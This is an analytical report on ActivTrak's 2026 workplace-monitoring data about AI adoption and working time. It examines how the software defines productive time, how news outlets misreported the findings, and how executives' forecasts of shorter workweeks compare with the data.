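# The ActivTrak findings and the promise that AI would free workers' time

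## What ActivTrak measured and how it defines its terms

The State of the Workplace is an annual report on how people spend their time at work computers. ActivTrak, a workplace monitoring software company in Austin, Texas, compiles it from the recorded activity of employees at organisations that use its software. The 2026 edition came out on 11 March 2026 and covers January 2023 to December 2025, when AI tools such as ChatGPT spread through offices.

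ActivTrak (2026) compared the activity of 10,584 employees in the 180 days before they began using AI with their activity in the 180 days after, and found that they spent more time in every category of work it measured. In the report's introduction, the company rejects the common expectation that AI would make the workday lighter. Yet it also found that the average workday was slightly shorter in 2025 than in 2023. In its press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak reported both that the workday was shrinking by 2% and that AI was "increasing the speed, density and complexity of work rather than reducing it". Whether these findings are compatible depends on whose activity each figure covers and on how ActivTrak defines words such as "workday" and "productive".

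### How the software records a day

An employer that buys ActivTrak installs a small program called the agent on each employee's computer. According to ActivTrak's list of the data it collects, the agent registers mouse movements, clicks and key presses in the active window, and stores which program was in use, when and for how long. It does not use the camera or log which keys a person presses. Employers can add window titles, full web addresses and screenshots through extra features.

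Each employer's account labels applications and websites as productive, unproductive or undefined, which means nobody has classified them yet. The label applies regardless of what the person is doing, so an hour of aimless tinkering in a spreadsheet counts as productive. Time on a useful but undefined website doesn't count as productive until an administrator reclassifies the site. Recorded productive time then goes up, even though nobody has changed their habits.

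ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time* explains how the software counts pauses. By default, the first two minutes without mouse or keyboard input count as active and the next five as passive, under the same label as whatever the person was doing before. Recording then stops until the person uses the mouse or keyboard again. In one of the company's examples, at a firm with longer limits, a man walks away from Excel for eight minutes and all eight count as productive. ActivTrak concedes that during such stretches it "cannot determine exactly what they are doing". Customers can change the limits, so a short absence may count at one company and not at another.

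ActivTrak mostly does not record work away from the screen, such as talking in a corridor, reading a printed contract or thinking for an hour. It can add scheduled in-person meetings from an employee's Outlook or Google calendar, but it counts them in a wider total, "work time", and not in productive time, which is the figure in the report. Recorded time can also rise because work has moved onto the screen. For example, if an employee starts messaging colleagues instead of walking over to them, time in chat rises even if they talk no more than before.

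The agent also doesn't record how good a document is, how many documents a person finishes or how the person feels. ActivTrak describes a rise in productive hours as "more output in less time", but it measured time spent in work applications rather than output. It also defines "burnout" narrowly, counting an employee as at risk after they spend more than 75% of the year well over the employer's target for productive hours, whether or not they feel exhausted.

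### The four data sets

The report's figures come from four groups.

| Data set | Who is in it | Period | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the main sample | 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations; more than 443 million hours | January 2023 to December 2025 | Everything without a note to the contrary, including AI adoption, workday length, focus, burnout and weekend work |
| B, the before-and-after sample | 10,584 employees at 376 companies | 180 days on each side of AI adoption | The increases in every work category |
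| C, the customer survey | 164 companies | Not stated | Whether customers measure AI's effects, and what worries them |
| D, the location sample | 130,177 employees at 401 companies | Within the same three years | Comparisons of remote, hybrid and office work |

The two findings therefore describe different people over different periods. The shorter workday is an average across the main sample, which includes both AI users and non-users, and compares one calendar year with another. The increase in time spent in every category was measured in a group about 6% as large, starting from when each person adopted AI.

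Even the main sample probably included different people at different times. Dividing 443 million hours by 163,638 employees gives about 2,700 hours each. At the report's average of roughly seven hours of screen time a day, that is about 390 working days, well short of three full years. Many employees must have joined or left during the period, so a change between 2023 and 2025 may partly reflect who was in the sample. The organisations are all ActivTrak customers, about 12% of the 9,500 that ActivTrak says it serves, and the report's methodology section has no explanation of how the company chose them.

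### How many employees use AI, and how much

In the main sample, the share of employees who use AI tools rose from 53% to 80% in two years. ActivTrak reports this increase of 27 percentage points as "up 52%", which is growth relative to the starting share. The average organisation had two AI tools in 2023 and seven in 2025, when 83% of organisations had six or more.

AI use was widespread and steady, but it took up little time. ActivTrak found that, on average, 92% of users kept using AI tools from one month to the next. The eightfold growth in AI time in the company's publicity was a rise from 0.1% to 0.8% of total hours, and 0.8% of an average day at the screen is a little over three minutes. Fifty-seven percent of users spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. Such brief use makes it harder to attribute large changes in the rest of the day to the tools, though a few minutes with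 a chatbot can lead to a good deal of other work.

The 0.8% may be too low because AI features inside other programs, such as Copilot in Word, are harder to detect than a visit to ChatGPT. ActivTrak's current method of detecting them on websites covers only a list of supported sites, requires a recent Windows agent and a browser extension, and does not yet work on Macs.

The 80% figure depends on a low threshold. The report's glossary doesn't define "AI user", but ActivTrak's product counts anyone with at least some AI activity in the period. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for the country as a whole. In a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults from the summer of 2026, 45% of workers said they use AI for their work at least once a month. The survey included people in every kind of job, even those who rarely use a computer,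 so the two figures don't contradict each other.

In October, ActivTrak released *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), which sorted people into finer categories by how many minutes a day they used AI. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes in AI tools across at least five sessions, regular users between 10 and 45 minutes, and light users less than 10, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). By that standard, most of the AI users in the March report would be light users.

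### The terms

The report's glossary contains these definitions, here slightly shortened:

- The workday is the time between the first and last activity on an employee's computer. Lunch and every other gap fall inside it.
- Total time is the average time an employee spends on a computer screen.
- Productive time is time in productive applications and sites, per person per day. It is the sum of focus time, collaboration and multitasking.
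- Focus time is work on a single task without interruptions, shifts of attention or collaboration.
- Collaboration is work time in meeting software and in chat and messaging applications.
- Multitasking is time in productive applications with frequent shifts of attention.
- Utilisation compares an employee's productive hours with a daily goal that the employer sets.

ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary*, a reference page for customers, lists the thresholds behind these terms. By default, an attention shift occurs when someone uses more than two productive applications or sites within a minute, and the software then counts the next three minutes as multitasking. The default settings don't count email as collaboration, so an uninterrupted hour of answering email can count as focus.

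ActivTrak's default utilisation goal is seven productive hours a day. It classes employees within 20% of that goal, from 5 hours 36 minutes to 8 hours 24 minutes, as "healthy", those above the range as "overutilised" and those below it as "underutilised". Many accounts from before November 2024 started with a goal of six hours and a margin of 30%. An employee with eight productive hours a day is therefore healthy under the newer defaults but overutilised under the older ones.

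### One day, scored

Take an invented budget analyst, Nadia, whose employer uses the current default settings.

| Time | What she does | How the software scores it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00–9:00 | Jumps constantly between inbox, spreadsheet and billing system | Multitasking, 1 h |
| 9:00–11:00 | Builds a forecast in a spreadsheet | Focus, 2 h |
| 11:00–11:45 | Presents slides in a video meeting | Collaboration, 45 min |
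| 11:45–12:45 | Locks her computer and settles a dispute with a supplier in person | Nothing |
| 12:45–13:30 | Eats lunch | Nothing |
| 13:30–14:00 | Shops online | Unproductive, 30 min |
| 14:00–16:00 | Writes a report | Focus, 2 h |
| 16:00–16:30 | Answers colleagues in a chat application | Collaboration, 30 min |
| 16:30–17:00 | Reads a printed contract with the computer locked, then sends a last email | Almost nothing |

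Her workday is 9 hours and her total time is 6 hours 45 minutes. Her productive time is 6 hours 15 minutes, made up of 4 hours of focus, 1 hour 15 minutes of collaboration and 1 hour of multitasking. That is 89% of the seven-hour goal, so her utilisation counts as healthy. She actually worked about 7 hours 45 minutes. The hour and a half of work not counted as productive includes the dispute with the supplier, which may have been her most useful work that day.

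A small change can affect the measures very differently. If Nadia answers one message on her laptop at nine in the evening, her workday grows from 9 hours to 13, while her productive time grows by a minute or two.

Now suppose that an AI tool lets her write the report in one hour instead of two. If she spends the second hour writing another report, her productive time stays the same, even though she has written twice as many reports. If she goes home an hour early instead, her productive time drops to 5 hours 15 minutes, and the software labels her day underutilised. ActivTrak classes employees who are underutilised for more than 75% of the year as at risk of "disengagement", so it would class her that way if this became her normal day. In this data, an employee who has free time because of AI looks the same as one who has too little to do.

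### Workload, hours and intensity

In ordinary speech, "working more" can mean an increase in any of three things. Workload is the amount of work a person has to do, hours worked are the time spent on it, and work intensity is the amount of work or effort per hour.

Hours and workload can move in opposite directions. Suppose a clerk processes 40 invoices in an eight-hour day, or five an hour. Her employer shortens the day to seven hours and gives her 42 invoices. Her hours have fallen by an eighth and her workload has risen by 5%, so she now has to process six invoices an hour, 20% more than before. But if software fills in half of each form, six invoices an hour may take less effort than five did before.

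ActivTrak's measure of productive time is a fair approximation of hours worked for someone whose job is nearly all on screen. The workday is a looser approximation because it includes the gaps. Multitasking and the share of the workday that is productive give some hint of intensity, but neither measures effort. ActivTrak has no direct measure of workload, because the agent doesn't record what anyone was asked to do. The report's conclusion that AI "does not reduce workloads" is inferred from time spent in applications. But people may spend more time in email because they have more to answer, because they write longer and better replies, or because they deal with the same messages more slowly.

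### The company's interest, and the value of its data

ActivTrak sells measurement software, and its report concludes that organisations should measure more. It calls the problem the "AI Measurement Gap", the gap between how widely organisations have adopted AI and how well they can tell what it does to work. ActivTrak describes closing this gap as "the central leadership challenge of 2026". Part of the evidence is the survey of the company's own customers, half of whom said they do not measure AI's impact on their workforce.

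On 8 April 2026, four weeks after the report, ActivTrak (2026) announced AI Insights, a paid addition to its software that tracks employees' use of AI and relates it to their productivity. The company cited the report's figures in the announcement. Sarah Altemus is a manager in the ActivTrak Productivity Lab, the research division that produces the report. Her *Closing the AI Measurement Gap* opens with the adoption figures and ends by recommending the product. ActivTrak reported 26% revenue growth for 2025, more than a million users and a new investment from the private equity firm Francisco Partners.

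ActivTrak's commercial interest is more likely to have affected its emphasis and vocabulary than to have led it to invent numbers. The company published several figures that fit poorly with its headline, including a shorter workday and a fall in burnout risk. But a finding that AI is changing work in ways managers cannot see is good for a company that sells software for monitoring work, and "workload" sounds more alarming than "time in applications".

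ActivTrak's sales page for the product, *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work*, advertises "no surveys or self-reporting required", which is also a real scientific advantage over most research on this question. Lazer and colleagues had to ask workers how many hours AI saves them, and to answer, a worker has to guess how long each task would have taken without it. ActivTrak's agent logs activity as it happens, whether the worker is enthusiastic or sceptical about AI. In the before-and-after sample, it had already recorded the "before" period when each person took up AI, so nobody had to reconstruct it from memory.

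## How news outlets in the United States, Russia and Bulgaria told the story

ActivTrak published its report with a press release on 11 March 2026. The same day, *The Wall Street Journal* covered the findings in an article that ActivTrak lists under the headline "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense." The newspaper had interviewed Gabriela Mauch, who heads the ActivTrak Productivity Lab, so it had probably seen the findings in advance.

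Most of the outlets that followed worked from the Journal's article, and a few from ActivTrak's text. Small differences in the numbers help to show which source an outlet used. In its release, ActivTrak put the sample at 163,638 employees and reported that time spent on email rose 104% and time on chat and messaging rose 145%. The Journal, as later writers quote it, combined these figures by saying that time on email, messaging and chat apps had "more than doubled", and gave human resources and accounting software as examples of business-management tools. Articles that give the sample as 164,000 workers and repeat the combined statement are probably based on the Journal's article, and most credit it.

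By 19 March, ActivTrak was listing coverage in Forbes, Inc., Bloomberg, Fortune, TIME and LinkedIn News. On 12 March, Forbes ran the headline "AI Was Supposed To Free Workers. Instead, It's Burying Them In Busywork". Six days later, Forbes wrote more cautiously in another headline that AI "may be intensifying work".

The idea that AI adds to work was already in circulation. In February the *Harvard Business Review* had published a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that reached much the same conclusion. On 10 March, the day before ActivTrak's release, Fortune ran an article headlined "The AI productivity paradox: More work, not less". Like the journalists who contrasted its findings with a broken promise, ActivTrak presented its data as a correction of earlier hopes. In *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*, Altemus recalls that employees expected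 AI to replace a large part of their work, and comments that some predictions "miss the mark".

### Outlets that used ActivTrak's own text

Burleigh's *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (2026), published in *Fortune*, is one of the fullest accounts. She quotes the report's introduction and its finding that "AI does not reduce workloads". She lists the increases in email, chat and business software separately and gives the correct sample for them, 10,584 users. She also includes predictions by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Eric Yuan of Zoom, who expects companies to move to a three- or four-day week.

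Burleigh goes further than the data in two places. She writes that AI is increasing strain "for most employees", but ActivTrak published averages, and an average can double while most people's days stay the same. If ten people each spend 30 minutes a day on email, and four of them go up to 108 minutes while the other six stay at 30, the average rises by 104%. She also writes that time rose across "every job responsibility", but ActivTrak's categories are kinds of software, and one responsibility, such as closing the monthly accounts, can involve several of them.

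Williams (2026) worded the findings more carefully in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads*, published on the technology news site IT Brief. She wrote in her opening paragraph that AI adoption "has coincided with" denser workdays, and in the same sentence that the average workday had become slightly shorter. Her wording tells readers that AI adoption and denser workdays occurred together, without claiming that one caused the other.

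### Outlets that followed the Journal

In the *Entrepreneur* magazine article *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*, Small (2026) asked how the promise that AI would handle busywork was turning out. He answered with the figures that the Journal had used and a quotation from Mauch. He closed by warning that, according to "the findings", AI could lead to cognitive overload, burnout and declining work quality.

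That warning did not come from ActivTrak. In *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, on the technology site Futurism, Landymore attributes nearly the same words to Aruna Ranganathan, who led the Berkeley study and spoke to the Journal about it. ActivTrak had found that burnout risk, which it defined narrowly, fell by 22%, to 5% of employees. Small's readers would have thought the company's data pointed towards burnout.

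Landymore credits the Journal for most of his figures, but his headline fits poorly with the research he describes. He explains that employees at the company in the Berkeley study used AI voluntarily and took on extra tasks without realising how much they were adding. This is different from being forced to work harder, though he also mentions that AI had raised expectations of speed.

Supercar Blondie's *New research suggests that AI is making people work harder than ever* contrasted the same data with Bill Gates's suggestion that people might work only two days a week within a decade. According to the article, ActivTrak's research "appears to throw that theory on its head". But the data end in December 2025, so they can show only that the change had not begun among the people in the sample, and cannot refute a prediction about the following ten years.

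The financial news outlet Benzinga also relied on the Journal but was more guarded, reporting in a short video that AI "may be increasing workloads". A newsletter, The Donut (2026), applied a different figure too broadly. It cited ActivTrak's 80% as evidence of AI adoption "among America's workforce", although the figure covers only employees whose computers ActivTrak's customers monitor.

### Coverage in Russian and other languages

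ForkLog is a Russian-language news site about the bitcoin industry that also publishes in English. Its *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption* (2026) appeared on 12 March and drew on both ActivTrak's report and the Journal. It includes details that most of the American articles lack, such as that ChatGPT's website rose from 19th to fifth among the most visited sites.

ForkLog also wrote that the statistics "refute the theory of reduced working hours", because AI users worked on average eight minutes longer than colleagues who didn't use the tools. But this gap doesn't show that anyone's workday grew, since people who already worked longer days may have been more likely to take up AI. ForkLog left out the figure that does measure a change over time, a fall in the average workday from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes.

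Kopylova's undated article on the Russian advice site Lifehacker.ru, *6 причин, почему ИИ заставляет нас работать больше* ("6 reasons why AI makes us work more"), is mostly about the Berkeley study, with ActivTrak's findings as supporting evidence. She calls the hope of finishing the same tasks faster and moving to a shorter working week an unattainable dream for now.

Kopylova reports that AI increases the "volume and complexity" of work, where ActivTrak wrote of "speed, density and complexity". The change is small, since ActivTrak also drew conclusions about workload. She then gives several reasons for the increase, taken from other research. In one international survey she cites, respondents said correcting AI's mistakes used up 37% of the time it saved. Such findings may help explain ActivTrak's results, but nobody has tested them on the employees in ActivTrak's data.

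Searches in Bulgarian found no article about the March report. The Hungarian outlet PCWPlus covered newer ActivTrak data in November. Its article, *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ* ("According to a study, people who regularly use AI spend more time working"), contrasted the data with predictions of shorter working weeks, this time by Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

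### Six articles compared

The table includes Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about concentration and office work. He published his commentary, *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, on 16 March.

| Article | Sample given | Figures chosen | Causal wording | Executives cited | Favourable findings included | How it describes ActivTrak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burleigh, *Fortune* | 10,584 | Increases of 27% to 346%; email, chat and business tools; shorter focus sessions | AI is "actually increasing strain" | Hassabis, Musk, Yuan | None | No description |
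| Small, *Entrepreneur* | 164,000 | Email and chat more than doubled; business software up 94%; focus down 9% | AI is "revving up" work | None | None | "Workforce analytics company" |
| Landymore, Futurism | Over 164,000 | As in *Entrepreneur*, plus the spread of AI | AI is "forcing employees to work harder" | None | Highest productivity at moderate AI use | "Software company" |
| Newport, own website | 164,000 | As in *Entrepreneur* | AI tools are "having this impact", for unclear reasons | None | None | "Software company" |
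| ForkLog | 164,000 | As in *Entrepreneur*, plus AI adoption and the eight-minute gap | AI "increased workload in nearly all areas" | None | Highest productivity at moderate AI use | No description |
| Kopylova, Lifehacker.ru | Almost 164,000 | Only the size of the sample | AI increases the volume and complexity of work | None by name | None | "Company" |

None of the six writers told readers that ActivTrak sells software for monitoring employees. The closest description was "workforce analytics company", the sort of phrase such companies use about themselves. A reader of Newport commented that it was "weak" to rely on a vendor of monitoring software that might have shaped the story to suit its message. Readers need to know what ActivTrak sells in order to judge its figures, although that doesn't make the figures wrong. PCWPlus did at least describe ActivTrak as a developer of software that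 measures productivity at work.

All six also left out the shorter workday and the fall in burnout risk. They left out two more results from ActivTrak's press release: 75% of employees kept what ActivTrak classes as healthy work patterns, the highest share in three years, and AI users spent 9% more days in such patterns than non-users.

None of the six articles used ActivTrak's findings that productive time rose by 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays, or that the share of employees at risk of disengagement grew from 19% to 23%. These figures would have suited a story about overwork, so their absence suggests that the writers were not looking only for bad news. Four of the articles contain almost the same short list of figures, probably because their writers reused the Journal's selection instead of choosing figures from the release themselves.

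### Why 10,584 became 164,000

The most common mistake in the coverage was attributing the increases in email, chat and business software to the whole main sample, when they come from the 10,584 employees in the before-and-after sample. Landymore wrote that ActivTrak examined the activity of over 164,000 workers for 180 days before and after they started using AI. ForkLog and Supercar Blondie also applied the before-and-after comparison to the larger group, and Small and Newport gave the 164,000 figure without indicating that it referred to a different group.

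The mistake is easy to make from ActivTrak's press release. The first paragraph gives the large sample, but the paragraph about what happened after AI adoption gives no sample size, and the figure of 10,584 is in a footnote at the end. Several writers who relied on the Journal made the same connection, so the newspaper may have made it too, or may have put the two facts close together.

A before-and-after comparison couldn't have covered all 164,000 people. Those who never took up AI have no adoption date, and those who were already using it when ActivTrak's records begin have no earlier data for comparison. Landymore reports that focus time stayed the same for "AI abstainers", which suggests that some of the 164,000 never started using AI.

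The difference between 10,584 and 163,638 people does not matter very much for statistical precision. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so in a simple random sample an average for the smaller group would have about four times the random error of one for the larger group. With this many people, either error would usually be small.

The larger problem is that the result may not apply to employees in general. The before-and-after sample included only people with ActivTrak records from both before and after they adopted AI. They may differ from other employees in how long they stayed in their jobs, what work they did or why they adopted AI when they did. Changes in the main sample were much smaller. Time spent on collaboration, which combines meetings with chat, rose by 34%, or 13 minutes a day. A reader who believes that email and chat time more than doubled for 164,000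 people will greatly overestimate the change ActivTrak recorded.

### Mauch's explanation

Several outlets repeated Mauch's explanation to the Journal of why people would spend more time working if AI makes tasks faster. She said that AI does create efficiency, but that the capacity it frees "immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". Landymore quotes her as adding that this is "where the creep is likely to happen", meaning the gradual growth of a person's tasks.

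The quotation changed as outlets repeated it. Small cut it off before the remark about creep. In ForkLog's English version, Mauch says that this is "where the unnoticed task expansion occurs", which omits her "likely" and presents as fact what she had called probable.

Her account is an interpretation of the data. To measure what she describes, ActivTrak would have to record how long a task took before AI, how long it takes now, and what the employee did with any time saved, and its software doesn't do this. It records that people spent more time in certain kinds of application after they began using AI, which could have other causes. AI might save no time and create extra messages and drafts, or people might start using AI because a new project has already made them busier.

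ActivTrak reported increases in every category it measured, but moving freed time from one kind of work to another can't increase the time spent on every kind. An employee might spend three hours a day writing documents and one hour on email. If AI saves her an hour of writing and she spends it on email, her email time doubles, but her writing time falls to two hours. If she uses the hour to write more documents instead, both figures stay the same.

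So the explanation can account for why time at work did not fall, but not for all of the rise. The additional time may have come from a longer day, from work away from the computer or from software outside ActivTrak's categories.

Mauch's account has some independent support. Ranganathan told the Journal that workers often use the time they save to do more, because AI makes additional tasks "feel easy and accessible". Her team had studied a single technology company. One of the researchers, in an interview with Counts for the University of California, described attending meetings there and conducting more than 40 interviews. Their evidence makes it plausible that the process Mauch describes happens in some workplaces, but it is still unknown how much of ActivTrak's increase it explains.

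### Newport's version

Newport says the findings fit a pattern he has seen many times. People expect a new technology to speed up an annoying part of office work and give them more time for leisure and concentrated work, but they end up busier without producing more of what matters. His earlier examples include email, mobile computing and video-conferencing.

Newport gives the most detail about email. It was quicker than fax or voicemail, but because it was so easy, people sent and received far more messages, which took over their days. He suspects that AI has a similar effect on small, self-contained tasks. People pass ideas back and forth with a chatbot, refine the same text repeatedly, and produce drafts of memos and slides that are often too poor to use.

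Newport doubts that the output that matters has risen at all, whereas in most of the coverage AI raises output but workers don't benefit. If he is right, workers gained no free time because there was little real gain to share.

ActivTrak's data fit Newport's theory but don't test it, because the software doesn't record which documents are valuable. Newport treats ActivTrak's focus time as equivalent to "deep work", his term for demanding work done with full concentration. But focus time can include routine email, so part of any fall in it could be in work he would call shallow.

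One of his readers, a software developer, described a different experience. Tasks that used to take a week now take an hour, with similar or better results. The work is easier, though constantly switching between tools "does add a certain stress". The developer still works roughly the same hours because the employer expects it.

AI lets the developer in that comment finish each task faster, but the time saved still belongs to the employer because the agreed working hours haven't changed. One person's account can't show how common this is, but it does show that a worker can gain no free time even when AI works well and makes the job easier.

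### The "productivity trap"

None of the six articles in the table uses the phrase "productivity trap", though some come close. Landymore describes a "vicious cycle" in the Berkeley study, in which AI raises expectations of speed and workers then rely more on AI to meet them. Kopylova similarly writes in Russian that "the circle closes" (*круг замыкается*) when people work more because of AI but feel that they aren't trying hard enough. *Why AI is Increasing Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026), from the marketing site OMR, uses the phrase "high-speed trap", also about the Berkeley study.

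The exact English phrase, "The AI Productivity Trap", comes from coverage of another survey. *Your AI Tools Are Creating Work, Not Saving It*, a web article that also discusses ActivTrak, traces the phrase to a summary on the site metaintro of a ResumeTemplates.com poll. In that poll, 31% of American workers said their workload had increased after their company introduced AI. The phrase thus referred to what workers said about their jobs, and the web article placed it beside ActivTrak's records of computer activity.

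"Trap" is a stronger word than "paradox", which *Fortune* used. A paradox is only a surprising combination, such as faster tools and more work. In a trap, something keeps people from getting out, and here it would be that every gain in speed leads to new demands. The argument behind the label runs like this:

1. Output has risen because workers get more done with AI.
2. Their workload has risen as well.
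3. So has their stress.
4. AI is the cause of these changes.
5. Therefore the promise that AI would give workers free time has failed.

According to an August article in Fortune (2026), workers "are not getting time back" but are getting more work in the same number of hours. The article combines ActivTrak's data with a survey that the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence conducted among 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries. Employees in the survey said that AI saved them more than two hours a day, and 60% felt pressure to use it to become more productive.

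The claims in such a story come from different groups of people. ActivTrak measured an increase in activity and inferred that workload had not fallen. The claims about time saved came from surveys. For stress, Burleigh relied on the Berkeley researchers and on a Boston Consulting Group study of "AI brain fry", the mental fatigue from supervising AI tools. A trap exists only if the same workers produce more, have more to do and feel worse. If AI raised output in some jobs and stress in others, each claim could be true without any worker being in a trap.

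Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. If people work faster, their workload can rise while their hours fall, which gives them more free time. This can happen even if stress rises, since a more exhausting day can still end earlier. The argument also needs the premise that working hours have not fallen. ActivTrak's figures on this are mixed, with the average workday becoming 9 minutes shorter while productive time within it grew by 19 minutes.

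Whether the promise "failed" also depends on when people expected the free time to arrive. Burleigh reports that Musk expects work to become voluntary in 10 to 15 years, so data from 2023 to 2025 can't refute that prediction. The data could show at most that workers had gained no free time so far, which is closer to Kopylova's description of the shorter week as a dream "for now".

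## What executives said AI would do to working time

Journalists compared ActivTrak's data with predictions that made three separate claims: AI will take over routine tasks, the working day or week will get shorter, and work will become optional. The first could come true without the second, and the second without the third. An AI assistant could answer all of a manager's email while she still works 40 hours a week, and a country could move to a four-day week in which nearly everyone still needs a job.

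### Routine tasks

Eric Yuan's company, Zoom, sells video-conferencing and AI tools for offices. In April 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that everyone would employ many "digital agents", AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. *'I hate working 5 days'* (Fore, 2026) reports that Yuan suggested one person could have thousands of them to answer email and attend meetings. The only timeframe he gave was his forecast of a shorter week within five years.

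ActivTrak compared its data with forecasts that were supposed to come true much sooner. Altemus cites a January 2025 McKinsey report in which employees expected AI to replace 30% of their work within a year. She also cites a June 2025 Thomson Reuters survey in which professionals expected AI to free five hours a week.

According to Thomson Reuters' *The data speaks*, professionals surveyed in 2024 expected AI to save them four hours a week within one year, eight within three years and twelve within five. Asked the same question in 2025, professionals expected to save five hours a week within a year, or about 240 hours annually. These are guesses by people who may buy the company's AI assistant, CoCounsel. Yet Croft (2025), in *AI to free up 240 hours per year for lawyers, report says*, wrote that professionals who use AI "will save" five hours, which presents the expectations of 2,275 respondents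 as a result.

Altemus compares the 30% forecast with the time people spend in AI tools, which is less than 1% of most users' hours. But time in a tool is a poor measure of how much work it replaces. If a chatbot takes two minutes to draft a letter that used to take 40, ActivTrak records two minutes of AI use. AI could replace a third of someone's work and still take up very little of her day. The increases in email and chat time are better evidence against the forecast, because people would probably spend less time on email if AI were taking it over.

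Some of the quoted predictions are about productivity rather than hours. Burleigh opened her March 2026 article by writing that technology executives had promised to turn workers into "superhumans" for whom work is optional. She was combining a word used by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, with a forecast by Elon Musk. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes more of the *Wired* interview in which Hassabis used the word. Responding to the fear of mass job losses, he said that new technology usually creates new and better jobs, and that AI tools would "supercharge our productivity" and "almost make us a little bit superhuman". He didn't mention shorter hours in the passage she quotes, and higher productivity doesn't necessarily lead to them.

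Thomson Reuters predicted that AI would save professionals time, but in two examples from its press release *AI set to save professionals 12 hours per week by 2029*, they spend that time working. The company compared the first year's saving to an extra colleague for every ten members of a team, because ten people who each save four hours a week save 40 hours in total, or one full-time week. It also estimated that an American lawyer could use the saved time to bill clients for another $100,000 of work.

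### Shorter days and weeks

Yuan has predicted a shorter week at least four times, varying the number of days and the conditions. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him asking whether people would need to work more than two or three days once there was "very mature AI technology". That September he told *The New York Times* that every company would support a three- or four-day week. BusinessGhana's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan says AI will shorten our workweek* records that at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October he gave the date as "five years out" and added "That's a goal". By April 2026 he expected a three-day week within five years, which moved the date from 2030 to 2031.

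Yuan did not promise this to everyone who has a job now. Burleigh (2025), in *Zoom's CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon*, reports his view that some jobs would disappear, with AI replacing entry-level engineers in writing code, and that new jobs would appear in managing code and agents. Tech.co's *Yet Another CEO Predicts a Shorter Workweek Thanks to AI* raises another open question, whether employers would still pay a full week's wage. Goldman (2024), in *Zoom's future isn't video, it's AI for work, says CEO Eric Yuan*, reports that the AI boom had Yuan himself working six days a week again, after some years of five.

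On *The Tonight Show* in February 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wondered what jobs would be like and asked, "Should we, you know, just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" *Bill Gates Predicts We Could Have A Two-Day Work Week By 2035* (Carpineti, 2025) includes a longer quotation, in which he called the future "a little bit unknown" and asked whether people would be able to shape it. Headline writers turned his question into a prediction, and a month after the show Fortune (2025) wrote that Gates was predicting a possible two-day week in just ten years. Gates had set no date for a shorter week. He mentioned the next decade as the period in which good medical advice and tutoring would become free and commonplace.

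Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects AI to make people busier, at least in the near term, although PCWPlus and others have cited him as predicting more leisure. In a Fox Business interview in August 2025, the presenter, Liz Claman, raised the subject of a four-day week. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Will Actually Make Us Busier in the Future* gives his answer at length. He was "afraid to say" that people would be busier than now, because faster work leaves more time to pursue new ideas. He then said that four-day weeks would probably come and that he hoped for them, but he didn't say when. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience at Stanford in April 2026 that AI agents "are harassing you, micromanaging you, and you're busier than ever". ActivTrak's findings fit his near-term expectation quite well.

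The investor Mark Cuban predicted the smallest reduction. In a post on X in March 2026, he wrote that "smart, bigger companies" would let employees build and use AI agents and would then cut the workday "by an hour to start", at the same pay (quoted in Royle (2026), *10 a.m. could be your new start time, thanks to AI*). For a full-time employee this means a 35-hour week, which is how Shibu (2026) presented it in *Entrepreneur*. Cuban gave no date either.

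Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, gives the longest timeline. He told Bloomberg TV in 2023 that today's children would probably work three and a half days a week. In April 2026 he told CBS News that the three-and-a-half-day week was 30 years away.

### Optional work

Musk made his best-known forecast on 19 November 2025, at a US-Saudi investment forum at the Kennedy Center in Washington. Boak (2025) reports that he and Huang were both there that day. According to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), Musk said that in the long term, "maybe it's 10-20 years", work would be optional, like playing sports or growing vegetables instead of buying them. Burleigh later gave the period as 10 to 15 years and the year of the forum as 2026.

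Musk also cautioned, in remarks that most of the coverage left out, that there was "a lot of work to get to that point" and that no useful humanoid robots existed yet. Fortune (2026) explains that his forecast depends on millions of robots joining the workforce, so it has little to do with the office software that ActivTrak monitors. When he repeated the forecast on a podcast soon afterwards, the host, Nikhil Kamath, remarked that parts of the world were already moving to shorter weeks. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk went further, describing future jobs as something like a hobby.

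Huang replied on stage in Washington that in the near term people would be more productive "and yet still be busier because we have so many ideas". He gave the example of radiology, where AI made it faster to study scans, so radiologists could see more patients and hospitals hired more radiologists.

### What would count against each forecast

A forecast can fail only once its date has passed, and only if someone can tell what failure would look like.

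| Forecast | When one can judge it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces 30% of employees' work (McKinsey's survey) | January 2026 | Employees still do nearly all their earlier tasks themselves |
| AI frees five hours a week (Thomson Reuters' survey) | Mid-2026 | The same tasks take about as long as before, including the time for checking AI's work |
| Three- or four-day week (Yuan) | 2030 or 2031 | Most companies still require five days |
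| Workday an hour shorter (Cuban) | No date | Large companies use agents widely but keep the eight-hour day |
| Optional work (Musk) | 2035 to 2045 | Most people still need wages to live |
| Three-and-a-half-day week (Dimon) | About 2056 | A full-time week is still close to five days |

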